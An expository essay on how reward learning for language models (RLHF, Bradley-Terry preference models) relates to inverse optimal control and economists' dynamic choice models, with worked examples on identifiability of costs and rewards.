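# What Reward Learning for Language Models Inherited from Inverse Optimal Control

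## Inferring goals from behavior: the problem and its history

Reward learning means inferring what people value from what they do or choose, and expressing the result as a score that an algorithm can maximize. Chatbot developers rely on it because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, but hardly anyone can write a formula for a good answer.

A single comparison can show the difficulty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

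The user may have chosen the answer because it correctly named Ramaphosa as president, or because they prefer longer answers or a model that admits it may be out of date. They might also have found the warning tedious but accepted it to get the right name. Each explanation would lead a developer to train a different chatbot.

### Rewards, policies and the two directions of inference

The forward problem is to find the actions that earn the most of a given reward, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward from behavior. A *reward* here represents the goal as a number that scores states, actions or answers. Control engineers usually minimize a *cost*, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state is called a *control law* in control theory and a *policy* in machine learning. Economists use "policy" for taxes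 and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences.

The usual setting for both problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

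$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

Text generation fits this setting, except that the reward is missing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The transition appends the token to the text, so nobody has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues note that many methods go further and treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, which leaves no later states to plan for.

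*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the basic challenge of inferring a reward in a Markov decision process (MDP) as separating what an agent gets now from what it expects to get later. A rater who compares two finished answers does not have to weigh immediate reward against later reward, and this simplification removes much of the difficulty.

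### What more data can and cannot settle

A reward can stay uncertain because the sample is small, which is a problem of *estimation*, or because even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it, which is a problem of *identification*. A reward is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if they would only narrow it to a set. All the rewards that would produce exactly the same data form an *equivalence class*.

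Cao and colleagues separate estimation from identification. If we observe an agent long enough for every state and action to recur many times, the frequencies of its actions in each state converge on its policy, and the frequencies of the states that follow each action in each state converge on the transition probabilities. But knowing both exactly still does not determine the reward. For example, adding a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracting it, adjusted for the discount, when the agent leaves does not change the best policy. This is called *potential shaping*.

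Comparisons of answers raise the same issue, but they also need a *choice model*, the assumed link between what people value and what they choose. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If 73 of 100 people prefer the Ramaphosa answer, the model gives a reward difference of about 1, though with only 100 people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. If a million people split the same way, the estimate would be accurate to within 0.005. But rewards of 1 and 0 would still fit the million choices exactly as well as rewards of 6 and 5. The extra 5 is a *prompt constant*, an amount added to the reward of every answer to one prompt, and it cancels in the subtraction.

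By contrast, more data may well show whether the user cared about accuracy or length. Comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones would separate the two motives, but even a billion pairs would not if the correct answer were always the longer one. Identification always depends on the kind of data, and some ambiguities that seem deep come only from a badly chosen set of questions. All of this also assumes that the choice model is correct. A mismatch between the assumed model and how people actually choose is called *misspecification*, and a larger sample does not fix it.

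The standard argument for inferring a reward instead of copying the behavior is *transfer*, the use of a reward learned in one setting to choose actions in another. Arora and Doshi (2018) observe in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, probably makes a copied policy unusable, while the reward remains valid.

Economists also infer preferences to predict the effects of policies with little precedent. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate, so past data offer little evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then used those preferences to simulate other taxes. The study found that lowering the tax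 on new cars and increasing the tax on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Rewards that explain behavior equally well in the original environment can lead to different behavior in a new one. This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to copy the behavior, but it can be a serious problem for transfer, which was the reason for inferring a reward in the first place.

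### From control laws to chatbots

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which costs a given control law minimizes. He worked on *linear-quadratic problems*, in which the system is linear and the cost is quadratic in state and control. A control law usually minimizes many different costs, and engineers call the search for them *inverse optimal control*.

Economists came to the question through prediction. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the government changes the conditions they face, so that a pattern in past behavior is a poor guide to the effects of a reform. An economist who wants to forecast those effects needs the preferences underneath. Daniel McFadden had by then modeled single choices by giving each option a value that the researcher can describe plus a random part that only the chooser knows. John Rust extended this in 1987 to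 choices with consequences over time. Rust's decision makers always take their best option, and they look erratic only because the researcher cannot see the random part. If that part follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values, the probability of each action is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing well afterwards, and $\tau$ sets the size of the random part.

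Stuart Russell posed the question in machine learning in 1998. According to an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, his reasons included that people and animals have no visible reward function, and that a machine learning a task from a demonstration may do better if it first learns the demonstrator's reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out three methods and identified the main obstacle as "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) became the name for inferring a reward from an agent's behavior, assuming the agent pursues that reward.

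Early IRL methods assumed that the demonstrator's behavior was clearly better than every alternative, but real demonstrations don't always fit that assumption. Starting in 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues modeled a demonstrator who takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Researchers have since applied IRL well beyond toy problems. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips.

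IRL still needs someone who can demonstrate the task. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that comparisons could replace demonstrations. In one of their examples, scrambling an egg, it is hard to write a reward function, but a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Researchers soon applied the method to text, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues gave it its standard form in InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions.

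The procedure has three steps. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of answers from that model, and the developer fits a *reward model* to the comparisons: a network, typically a language model with its output layer swapped for a single number, that scores an answer to a prompt. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The name for all this is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and the last step maximizes

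$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It charges the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the one that imitated the written answers, and beta is its weight. With no penalty, training tends to drift toward poor answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

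According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), RLHF remains the predominant way of aligning language models. Liu and colleagues list reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards among the extensions of RLHF. In this method, a rule checks the answer, which is often possible in mathematics and coding. Written standards can replace some of the raters, but Constitutional AI, Rawat's main example, still trains a preference model on comparisons, which come from a model's judgments against a short list of principles.

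### Documented influence and shared mathematics

Calling any of this an inheritance suggests that each group learned from an earlier one, and recent accounts disagree about where the ideas came from. Cao and colleagues trace IRL to the early days of optimal control and to Kalman. Rawat traces a line from McFadden's choice model through Rust's to Ziebart's version of IRL, and then to direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

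Control theory did influence IRL, and the evidence is clearest in robotics. Bagnell (2015) preferred the name "inverse optimal control" throughout *An Invitation to Imitation*, a roboticist's summary of how machines learn from demonstrations. Bagnell argued that reinforcement learning treats the system under control as unknown, whereas researchers who infer costs from demonstrations typically have a model of it, and that the older name keeps the connection to Kalman's paper. Rawat and Rust trace a chain of work from Kalman to studies of human movement around 2010, then to approximations by Levine and Koltun in 2012 that made larger problems manageable, and finally to Guided Cost Learning in 2016, whose subtitle contains "Deep Inverse Optimal Control". In their account, the control tradition merged with IRL in Guided Cost Learning.

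The start of the control lineage is less certain. Cao and colleagues, writing 57 years after Kalman, say that IRL has roots in his problem. This means only that Kalman worked on the problem first, and it isn't evidence that Russell took the question from him.

Among the economists, Rust built on McFadden, according to a survey Rust co-authored. The likeness between Rust's work and IRL is mathematical. Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula for action probabilities from a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, one chooses the most random policy among all those that match the observed behavior on chosen measures. Their derivation involves no hidden part of the reward. The formula also has a different meaning in IRL, where the agent itself randomizes and in effect earns a bonus for doing so.

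Rawat and Rust describe the origins of the two fields as independent, and later episodes fit that description. As late as 2021, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi and colleagues reported "previously unknown connections" between methods from economics and machine learning. In 2024 another group derived the formula from Gumbel shocks again. Rawat's line from McFadden to language models is useful for seeing which equations resemble each other, but it is a poor guide to which researchers had read each other's work.

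Reward models for text also draw on the Bradley-Terry model, which is McFadden's formula for the case of two options. Bradley and Terry published it two decades before McFadden published his, and Rawat credits them for it, as do Liu and colleagues.

Rawat denies that RLHF is an inverse problem in the sense of IRL, arguing that the analyst only wants a reward to optimize, not an explanation of observed behavior. Sun and van der Schaar treat the same training as a case of IRL. Rawat has a point about the rater, who, unlike a demonstrator, does not act in an environment or weigh later states. But choosing between two answers is still behavior, and fitting a reward to those choices still means inferring goals from behavior. Rawat's own survey cites identification results from IRL to warn that comparisons do not fully determine the reward.

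The word "inherited" is fair for robotics, where researchers read Kalman and said so, but less exact for language models. Reward modeling for text took its formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, and Kalman's question would apply to it even if nobody in the field had heard of him.

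## Finding the costs that explain a control law

Control engineers normally choose a cost and then compute the law that minimizes it. By the early 1960s they could routinely do this computation for linear systems, but they had no routine way to choose the cost. The aerospace engineers Reynolds and Rynaski admitted in 1963 that they adjusted the weights until they liked the resulting controller, so that "the real criterion of performance is judgment". Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, quote this admission as a reason to work backwards from a control law to the costs it minimizes.

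Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, solved a few simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, treated a whole class of systems and looked for every cost for which a given control law is optimal. He hoped to learn what all optimal laws have in common, and to separate the laws that are optimal for some cost from those that are optimal for none.

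Kalman made five assumptions. Two of them make the problem linear-quadratic with constant coefficients. The others are that the control law is linear and constant, that the controller can measure every state variable, and that there is only one control. In symbols,

$$\dot x = Ax+Bu,\qquad u=-Kx,\qquad J=\int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Qx+r\,u^2\right)dt.$$

Here $x$ lists the state variables, $u$ is the control, and $K$ holds the *gains*, the numbers that turn the state into an action. The symmetric matrix $Q$ determines how much each state adds to the cost, and the positive number $r$ determines how much control effort adds. An observer knows $A$, $B$ and $K$ and wants to find $Q$ and $r$. Kalman also wanted the cost to be *nonnegative*, meaning that $x^\top Qx$ never falls below zero. Without that condition, a cost could reward the system for being far from its target.

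### From the gains back to the cost

The usual route from cost to law goes through the cost still to come. If the controller acts as well as possible from state $x$ onwards, the total future cost is $x^\top Px$ for some symmetric matrix $P$. At every instant the best control minimizes the cost being paid now plus the rate of change of the future cost, and at the minimum the two cancel:

$$0=\min_u\left[x^\top Qx+r\,u^2+2x^\top P(Ax+Bu)\right].$$

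The minimum lies at $u=-\tfrac1r B^\top Px$. Putting this back into the bracket gives the *Riccati equation*,

$$A^\top P+PA-\tfrac1r PBB^\top P+Q=0.$$

A designer knows $Q$ and $r$, solves this quadratic equation for $P$, and reads off the gains $K=\tfrac1r B^\top P$. An observer who already has the gains can insert them, and two linear equations remain:

$$B^\top P=rK,\qquad Q=r\,K^\top K-A^\top P-PA.$$

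The first equation restricts $P$, and the second gives a cost for each $P$ that satisfies the first. The observer then discards any cost that can be negative. None of these steps requires solving a control problem.

With a single state variable, $\dot x=ax+bu$ and $u=-kx$, every matrix becomes a number. The first equation gives $P=rk/b$, and the second becomes

$$\frac qr=k\left(k-\frac{2a}{b}\right).$$

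The control law depends only on the ratio of the weights $q$ and $r$. Doubling both doubles the cost of every possible path but doesn't change which path has the lowest cost, so observing this controller cannot determine their individual values.

The formula also rules out some control laws. When $a=b=1$, the system drifts away from its target if left alone. A gain of 3 implies that the state weight is three times the control weight. A gain of 1.5 also brings the system back to its target, though slowly, but it implies $q/r=-0.75$, so any quadratic cost that this controller minimizes would have to reward distance from the target.

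### One cart, many costs

A second state variable brings in an ambiguity that is harder to dismiss than the scale. Consider a cart on a frictionless track, with position $x_1$ measured from a target, velocity $x_2$, and a motor that sets the acceleration:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=u.$$

Engineers call this system a *double integrator*. Suppose that the motor follows $u=-x_1-2x_2$ and that the control weight is 1. The product $B^\top P$ is the second row of $P$, so the first equation fixes that row at $(1,2)$. By symmetry only the top left entry $p$ stays unknown. The second equation then gives

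$$P=\begin{bmatrix}p&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&2-p\\2-p&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

This cost is nonnegative when $(2-p)^2\le 2$, so every $p$ from 0.586 to 3.414 explains the law. Written out, the cost at each instant is

$$x_1^2+2(2-p)\,x_1x_2+2x_2^2+u^2.$$

The product $x_1x_2$ is positive when the cart is moving away from the target and negative when it is approaching. Moving away therefore costs more than approaching at the same speed and distance when $p=1$, but less when $p=3$. Someone reading the two sets of weights would infer different preferences, even though the carts would move identically.

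The term $x_1x_2$ is the time derivative of $x_1^2/2$, so its integral over the whole run depends only on where the cart starts and ends. The cart ends at the target, and the controller can't change where it starts. Changing $p$ therefore adds the same amount to the cost of every path that reaches the target, as potential shaping does with rewards.

The same argument works for the rate of change of any smooth function of position, including non-quadratic terms such as $x_1^3x_2$, which comes from $x_1^4/4$. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) reports that Suga had earlier found both kinds of freedom in the cost for a double integrator. Suga's costs included $x_1^2+\alpha x_1x_2+x_2^2$ for any real $\alpha$, and others with higher powers of $x_1$.

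Yokoyama thought such examples unrealistic, because many of the costs can go negative. With $\alpha=10$, a cart one unit from the target and approaching at unit speed would have a state cost of $-8$. Requiring a nonnegative cost limits $\alpha$ to values between $-2$ and 2. It also rules out the higher powers. Yokoyama proved that if a linear law is optimal for a controllable linear system (one that the control can steer to any state), a nonnegative cost must be quadratic. The theorem covers costs that are polynomial in the state and quadratic in the control. This mild condition therefore reduces an infinite family of costs to one with a single bounded parameter, but it doesn't determine that parameter's value.

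In larger systems, a control law leaves the cost less determined. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, derived a formula for all the state weights that fit a given linear law when the control weights are fixed. The answer is unique only if $B$ is square and invertible, which requires as many independent controls as state variables. Few mechanical systems have that many, since a motor usually acts on velocity and changes position only through it. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for any two costs to yield the same law, even with nonlinear systems or non-quadratic costs.

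Yokoyama's example of a practical problem is a rocket that must hold a course, using three thrusts to control three positions and three velocities. A matrix $R$ replaces the number $r$. The cost has 21 state weights and 6 control weights, which leaves 26 unknowns after fixing the overall scale. The control law has only 18 gains, so at least eight of the unknowns remain free.

If the three directions do not interact, two of those eight are easy to interpret. Tripling every weight on vertical motion and vertical thrust does not change how the rocket flies, because there is no tradeoff between vertical errors and errors in the other directions. An observer therefore cannot learn from the rocket's flight how much vertical error its designers would accept to avoid a meter of sideways error.

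### Laws that no ordinary cost explains

Many costs fit the law $u=-x_1-2x_2$. For the similar law $u=-x_1-x_2$ there are none of the kind Kalman allowed. This law is stable and always brings the cart to the target. But the same calculation gives

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&1-p\\1-p&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

with a weight of $-1$ on squared speed whatever the value of $p$. A different control weight doesn't help, because it multiplies all of $Q$ and leaves the sign alone.

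For a general law $u=-k_1x_1-k_2x_2$, the weight on speed is $k_2^2-2k_1$, so a nonnegative cost requires $k_2^2\ge 2k_1$. This condition limits how far the cart can overshoot. Released at rest one meter from the target, a cart that satisfies it overshoots by at most about 4 centimeters. The law $u=-x_1-x_2$ violates the condition, and under it the cart overshoots by about 16 centimeters.

Kalman's central theorem turns this into a test that works for any number of state variables. Imagine cutting the feedback loop, feeding in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ at the cut, and comparing it with the wave that comes back. The *return difference* is the wave that went in minus the wave that returned, as a fraction of the first:

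$$1+K(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B.$$

A stable law is optimal for some cost in Kalman's class exactly when the magnitude of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. Engineers had used the return difference for decades, because a magnitude above 1 means feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. Kalman's theorem connected this older standard of good design with the newer idea of minimizing a cost.

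For the cart, the squared size is

$$1+\frac{k_2^2-2k_1}{\omega^2}+\frac{k_1^2}{\omega^4}.$$

At high frequencies the middle term dominates the last one, so the test again reduces to $k_2^2\ge 2k_1$. Under the law that fails, the size drops to 0.87 at $\omega=\sqrt2$, where feedback makes variations worse. The free weight $p$ does not appear in the expression because position and velocity are a quarter of a cycle apart in a steady oscillation, so their product averages to zero.

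Multiple controls must also be consistent with each other. In 1973 Jameson and Kreindler published necessary and sufficient conditions for a gain matrix to come from a quadratic cost with any number of controls. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) restates conditions of this kind. With the sign convention used here, $KB$ must have a full set of real eigenvectors, no negative eigenvalues, and the same rank as $K$.

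These conditions follow from $RKB=B^\top PB$, whose right-hand side is symmetric and nonnegative. Suppose there are two motors and $R$ penalizes each one separately. If a push from the first motor makes the law reduce the second motor's push, then a push from the second must make it reduce the first's. With one control, $KB$ is a single number and the conditions rule out little. Even $u=-x_1-x_2$ satisfies them, because they guarantee suitable matrices $R$ and $P$ but not a nonnegative $Q$.

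All these exclusions depend on which costs one is willing to consider. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear law of the form $u=-Kx$ becomes optimal once the cost may contain products of state and control. One such cost is easy to write down:

$$(u+Kx)^\top R\,(u+Kx).$$

A cost that is zero when the controller follows the law and positive otherwise explains any law, good or bad, so an observer learns nothing from it beyond the law itself. Kreindler and Jameson found that the same holds for controllers with internal memory if the cost may also contain derivatives of the control.

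Not every cost with a cross term is so empty. The rejected law $u=-x_1-x_2$ minimizes the integral of

$$x_1^2+x_1u+u^2,$$

which is never negative and looks no stranger than the costs above. It comes from the cost with weight $-1$ on speed by adding $x_2^2+x_1u$, the time derivative of $x_1x_2$. Whether this law counts as optimal therefore depends on whether one admits the term $x_1u$, and no observation of the cart can decide that. Finding a cost that fits is evidence that an agent pursues a goal only if the allowed costs exclude a good many laws.

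### The search for the human operator's criterion

Obermayer and Muckler tried the inverse method on people a year after Kalman's paper. They worked for the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a contract with NASA, and they wanted to know what a person is trying to achieve when steering a vehicle or tracking a target. Researchers already suspected that skilled operators optimize something, but two of them, McRuer and Krendel, wrote in 1957 that they would be "hard put to specify the precise optimum toward which the subject strives".

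Others had guessed a criterion and tested it. In 1960 Leonard varied the parameters of two operator models and found that trained people often came close to the smallest possible mean squared error. Obermayer and Muckler instead hoped to compute the criterion from the behavior.

They ran no new experiments. Earlier researchers had fitted equations to people who watched an error on a display and moved a control to cancel it, and Obermayer and Muckler used those equations as their control laws. The simplest model has a gain $K_1$, a time constant $T_1$ for the sluggishness of the response, and a reaction delay. Since the inverse method needs both a system and a law, they counted the operator's sluggishness as part of the system and only the gain as the law:

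$$\dot x=-\frac{x}{T_1}+u,\qquad u=-kx,\qquad k=\frac{K_1}{T_1}.$$

With the control weight at 1, the formula for one state variable gives the weight on error as $k(k+2/T_1)$.

For larger models, Obermayer and Muckler had too few equations. With three state variables, $Q$ has six distinct entries, but the law has only three gains. They fixed the control weight at 1 and set every off-diagonal entry of $Q$ to zero, which left three unknowns for three equations. They also dropped the reaction delay, assuming that it was involuntary and therefore not part of the operator's attempt to track well. If they had kept it, the operator's action would have depended on past states and Kalman's theory would not have applied.

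For the simplest models, all the weights were positive. In one condition, $K_1$ was 3.35 and $1/T_1$ was 1.13, which gives a weight of 22.9. Weights in the other conditions ranged from 6.82 to 507.

Obermayer and Muckler were encouraged that Elkind and Forgie had reported in 1959 a roughly constant product of gain and bandwidth. An operator with a constant criterion would produce that pattern when $k$ is large, because the weight is then roughly $k^2$. But the computed weights differ by a factor of 74, which makes a single criterion for all the conditions unlikely.

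The results for a harder task were worse. In eight cases from experiments by Adams, the operator's movements set the rate at which the controlled quantity changed, and the full model had three state variables. In all eight, the weight on the error was positive, from 64 to 5,346, and the weight on the third variable was negative, from $-11.9$ to $-64.4$. Taken literally, the negative weights mean that the operators wanted the error to accelerate.

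Obermayer and Muckler did not take it literally, and they offered several explanations. The data were few, generally from one person per condition, and different investigators had fitted different equations. The operators might have been minimizing something non-quadratic, such as the absolute error. Experimenters had also told them little more than to keep the error small, without specifying how much effort to spend on it, so different people may have been doing "different tasks at their own whimsy".

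Obermayer and Muckler's most developed explanation for the negative weights was that the fitted models omitted some of the operators' responses. Kalman's theory requires a response to every state variable, and the models with negative weights lacked some of these. Either the operators were predicting the missing variables from the ones they could see, or they were responding to the missing variables but the measurements were too coarse to show it. When Obermayer and Muckler added a response to one missing variable in one model, a moderate amount was enough to remove the negative weights.

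Their table supports this explanation more strongly than they noted. In all eight cases the negative weight is minus twice the model's gain, for example $-64.4$ where the gain is 32.2. Similarly, the cart's speed weight is $k_2^2-2k_1$, which becomes $-2k_1$ when the law does not depend on speed ($k_2=0$). Adams's equation does not respond to the third variable, so any positive gain in that equation must produce a negative weight. Off-diagonal entries in $Q$ would not have changed this, because the law alone fixes the weight on the last variable.

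So the negative weights came from the form of the equation chosen for the fit and are not evidence of what the operators wanted. Obermayer and Muckler called their data inconclusive, which seems right. The study is an early case of misspecification, in which an error in the model of the person looked like a strange preference.

### When only one cost fits

Researchers have recently studied which kinds of data would make the cost unique. One kind comes from a controller with a deadline. The free term in the cart's cost cancels because the cart always ends at the target. If the run stops at time $T$, the cart may still be some distance from it, and that distance depends on the control. Changing the weight on $x_1x_2$ then changes the best law, unless a penalty on the final position changes to compensate.

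Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, call the difference between the two settings a "sharp contrast". They studied controllers that run indefinitely in discrete steps and gave an exact condition for when a second cost fits the same control law. In their example, the current velocity is added to the position at each step, and the cost is position squared plus control squared. Adding a small multiple of the change in squared position between steps to this cost does not change the control law. Their estimator still recovers the correct gains as the data grow, but the cost it returns with them may not be the true one.

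A deadline helps for another reason as well: it makes the gains change over time. For $\dot x=u$ with cost $4x^2+u^2$ and no charge at the end, the best gain is

$$k(t)=2\tanh\big(2(T-t)\big).$$

The gain is 1.93 with one second left and 0.39 with a tenth of a second left, when there is little future error to prevent. In an infinite run, the gain would stay constant at 2.

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) uses changes in the gain $K$ over time to recover the cost and the dynamics together. An observer of the moving system sees $A-BK$ and cannot separate $A$ from $B$ if $K$ is constant. When $K$ changes, the same $A$ and $B$ must account for every observed value of $A-BK$. Any change in the gains is enough to separate them when there is one control, but with several controls, the changes must involve every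 control and every combination of controls.

Even with a deadline, more than one cost can explain the same control law. Yu and Ni prove that this is always the case when there are fewer controls than state variables, all the states have positive weights, and the final charge is unrestricted. They remove this freedom by assuming that the final charge is a known multiple of $Q$, and they set the overall scale by fixing the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$. The cost is then unique if any change in the weights that is still allowed would change the optimal gains. They check this by computing a single number, which must be above zero. When it is close to zero, small measurement errors cause large errors in the weights.

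Two carts that don't interact fail that check with or without a deadline, because the relative scale of their two costs is undetermined. The assumption about the terminal cost also calls for some caution. It is convenient, and Yu and Ni note that designers often use it, but we can't confirm it from the trajectories it helps us interpret.

Cao, Li and colleagues consider an observer who already knows $Q$ and the terminal cost and wants only the control weights. The weights are unique if and only if no fixed combination of the controls stays at zero throughout the run. If two thrusters always fire equally, their difference is always zero, so the data don't determine the cost of firing them unequally.

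Many real controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first step, and plan again, so their deadline keeps moving. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) shows that much of the advantage of a deadline then disappears, because an observer sees only first steps, which all follow the same fixed rule. With $n$ state variables and $m$ controls, that rule has $mn$ gains, plus $m$ constants if the cost has linear terms. However long the record, it cannot determine more unknown weights than the rule has gains and constants.

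This ambiguity does not matter for predicting the same controller, though. Jin and colleagues prove that all the costs that reproduce the observed steps also give the same first step at every state in the *affine hull* of the observed states, which is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through them. A cart has only two state variables, so three observed states that do not lie on one line are enough to predict its first step from any state, as long as the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same. The observer would learn nothing more about the cost from further exact observations.

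## Finding the rewards that explain a policy

Kalman's observer could write equations for the cost because the control was continuous. A motor can push slightly harder or softer, and at the best setting neither change helps, so the slope of the total cost is zero there. But people often choose from a short list, as when a driver turns left or right, or a worker accepts or declines a job offer. If we know that someone took the best action, we know only that no other action was better.

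A small example is enough to work through the theory. Suppose a person either exercises or rests each day. Exercise makes them fit the next day and rest makes them unfit, whatever their condition today. That gives two states, fit and unfit, and two actions. The discount factor is 0.9.

### When the agent always takes the best action

Say that this person exercises every day, and that doing so is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterize all the rewards that would explain such a policy. In the simplest version the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, and $a_1$ stands for whichever action the policy takes. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The value of following the policy forever is today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state:

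$$V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

Today's reward is the same for every action, so the best action is the one that leads to the most valuable states on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition this way: $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$ in every state and for every other action $a$. Inserting the formula for $V$ gives

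$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ge 0.$$

This gives one inequality for each state and each action the agent does not take there. In the exercise example, they all reduce to $R(\text{fit})\ge R(\text{unfit})$. Daily exercise therefore shows that the person likes being fit at least as much as being unfit, but not how strong any preference is.

It could also be absent. If the reward is the same in every state, all states have the same value, so both sides of the condition are equal and every policy is optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the all-zero reward as an example of a "highly degenerate" solution. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude that reward but still allow one that favors fitness by a billionth.

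Ng and Russell's remedy was to use linear programming to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the separation could grow forever. If rewards must lie between $-1$ and 1, the greatest separation comes from giving 1 to being fit and $-1$ to being unfit. Someone who cared only slightly about fitness would get the same two numbers, because the limit, not the behavior, determines the strength of the inferred preference.

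The ambiguity grows if the reward can depend on the action too, so that exercise itself may be pleasant or unpleasant. Metelli and colleagues described the whole set of fitting rewards in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the version for a fixed number of steps. Without a deadline, every reward that fits has the form

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-g(s,a).$$

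Here the *gap* $g(s,a)$ is how far an action falls short of the best one, counting its consequences. It is zero for the action the agent takes and can be any nonnegative number for the others. $V$ can be any function of the state.

With two states and two actions, this leaves two values and two gaps to choose, or four numbers for four unknown rewards. So perfect behavior narrows the rewards to a region but doesn't determine any of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes this region as a cone, because any positive multiple of a fitting reward also fits, and so does the sum of two fitting rewards.

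The gaps stay hidden because a perfect agent always takes the better action, however small the difference. If being fit is worth 10 more per day than being unfit, skipping a session loses 10 tomorrow, which is worth 9 today. A perfect agent will then exercise every day whether a session requires 1 or 8.9 units of effort, and will never exercise if it requires 9.1. An observer who sees daily exercise cannot tell whether the effort is trivial or nearly outweighs the benefit.

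### When better actions are only more likely

Now suppose that the person exercises on 80 percent of days, whether fit or unfit, and rests on the other 20 percent. No perfectly optimal agent would do this unless the two actions were exactly tied. The usual model is an *entropy-regularized* agent, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

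The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, and its average in a given state is $\lambda$ times the *entropy* of the policy there. The weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $\tau$ in Rust's model. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the agent chooses almost evenly among the actions.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards explain the behavior of such an agent. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows, as before, but now count future entropy bonuses in that value. The best achievable value and the policy that achieves it are

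$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the policy and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s).$$

The reward follows by moving the other terms across. This is their Theorem 1:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v(s').$$

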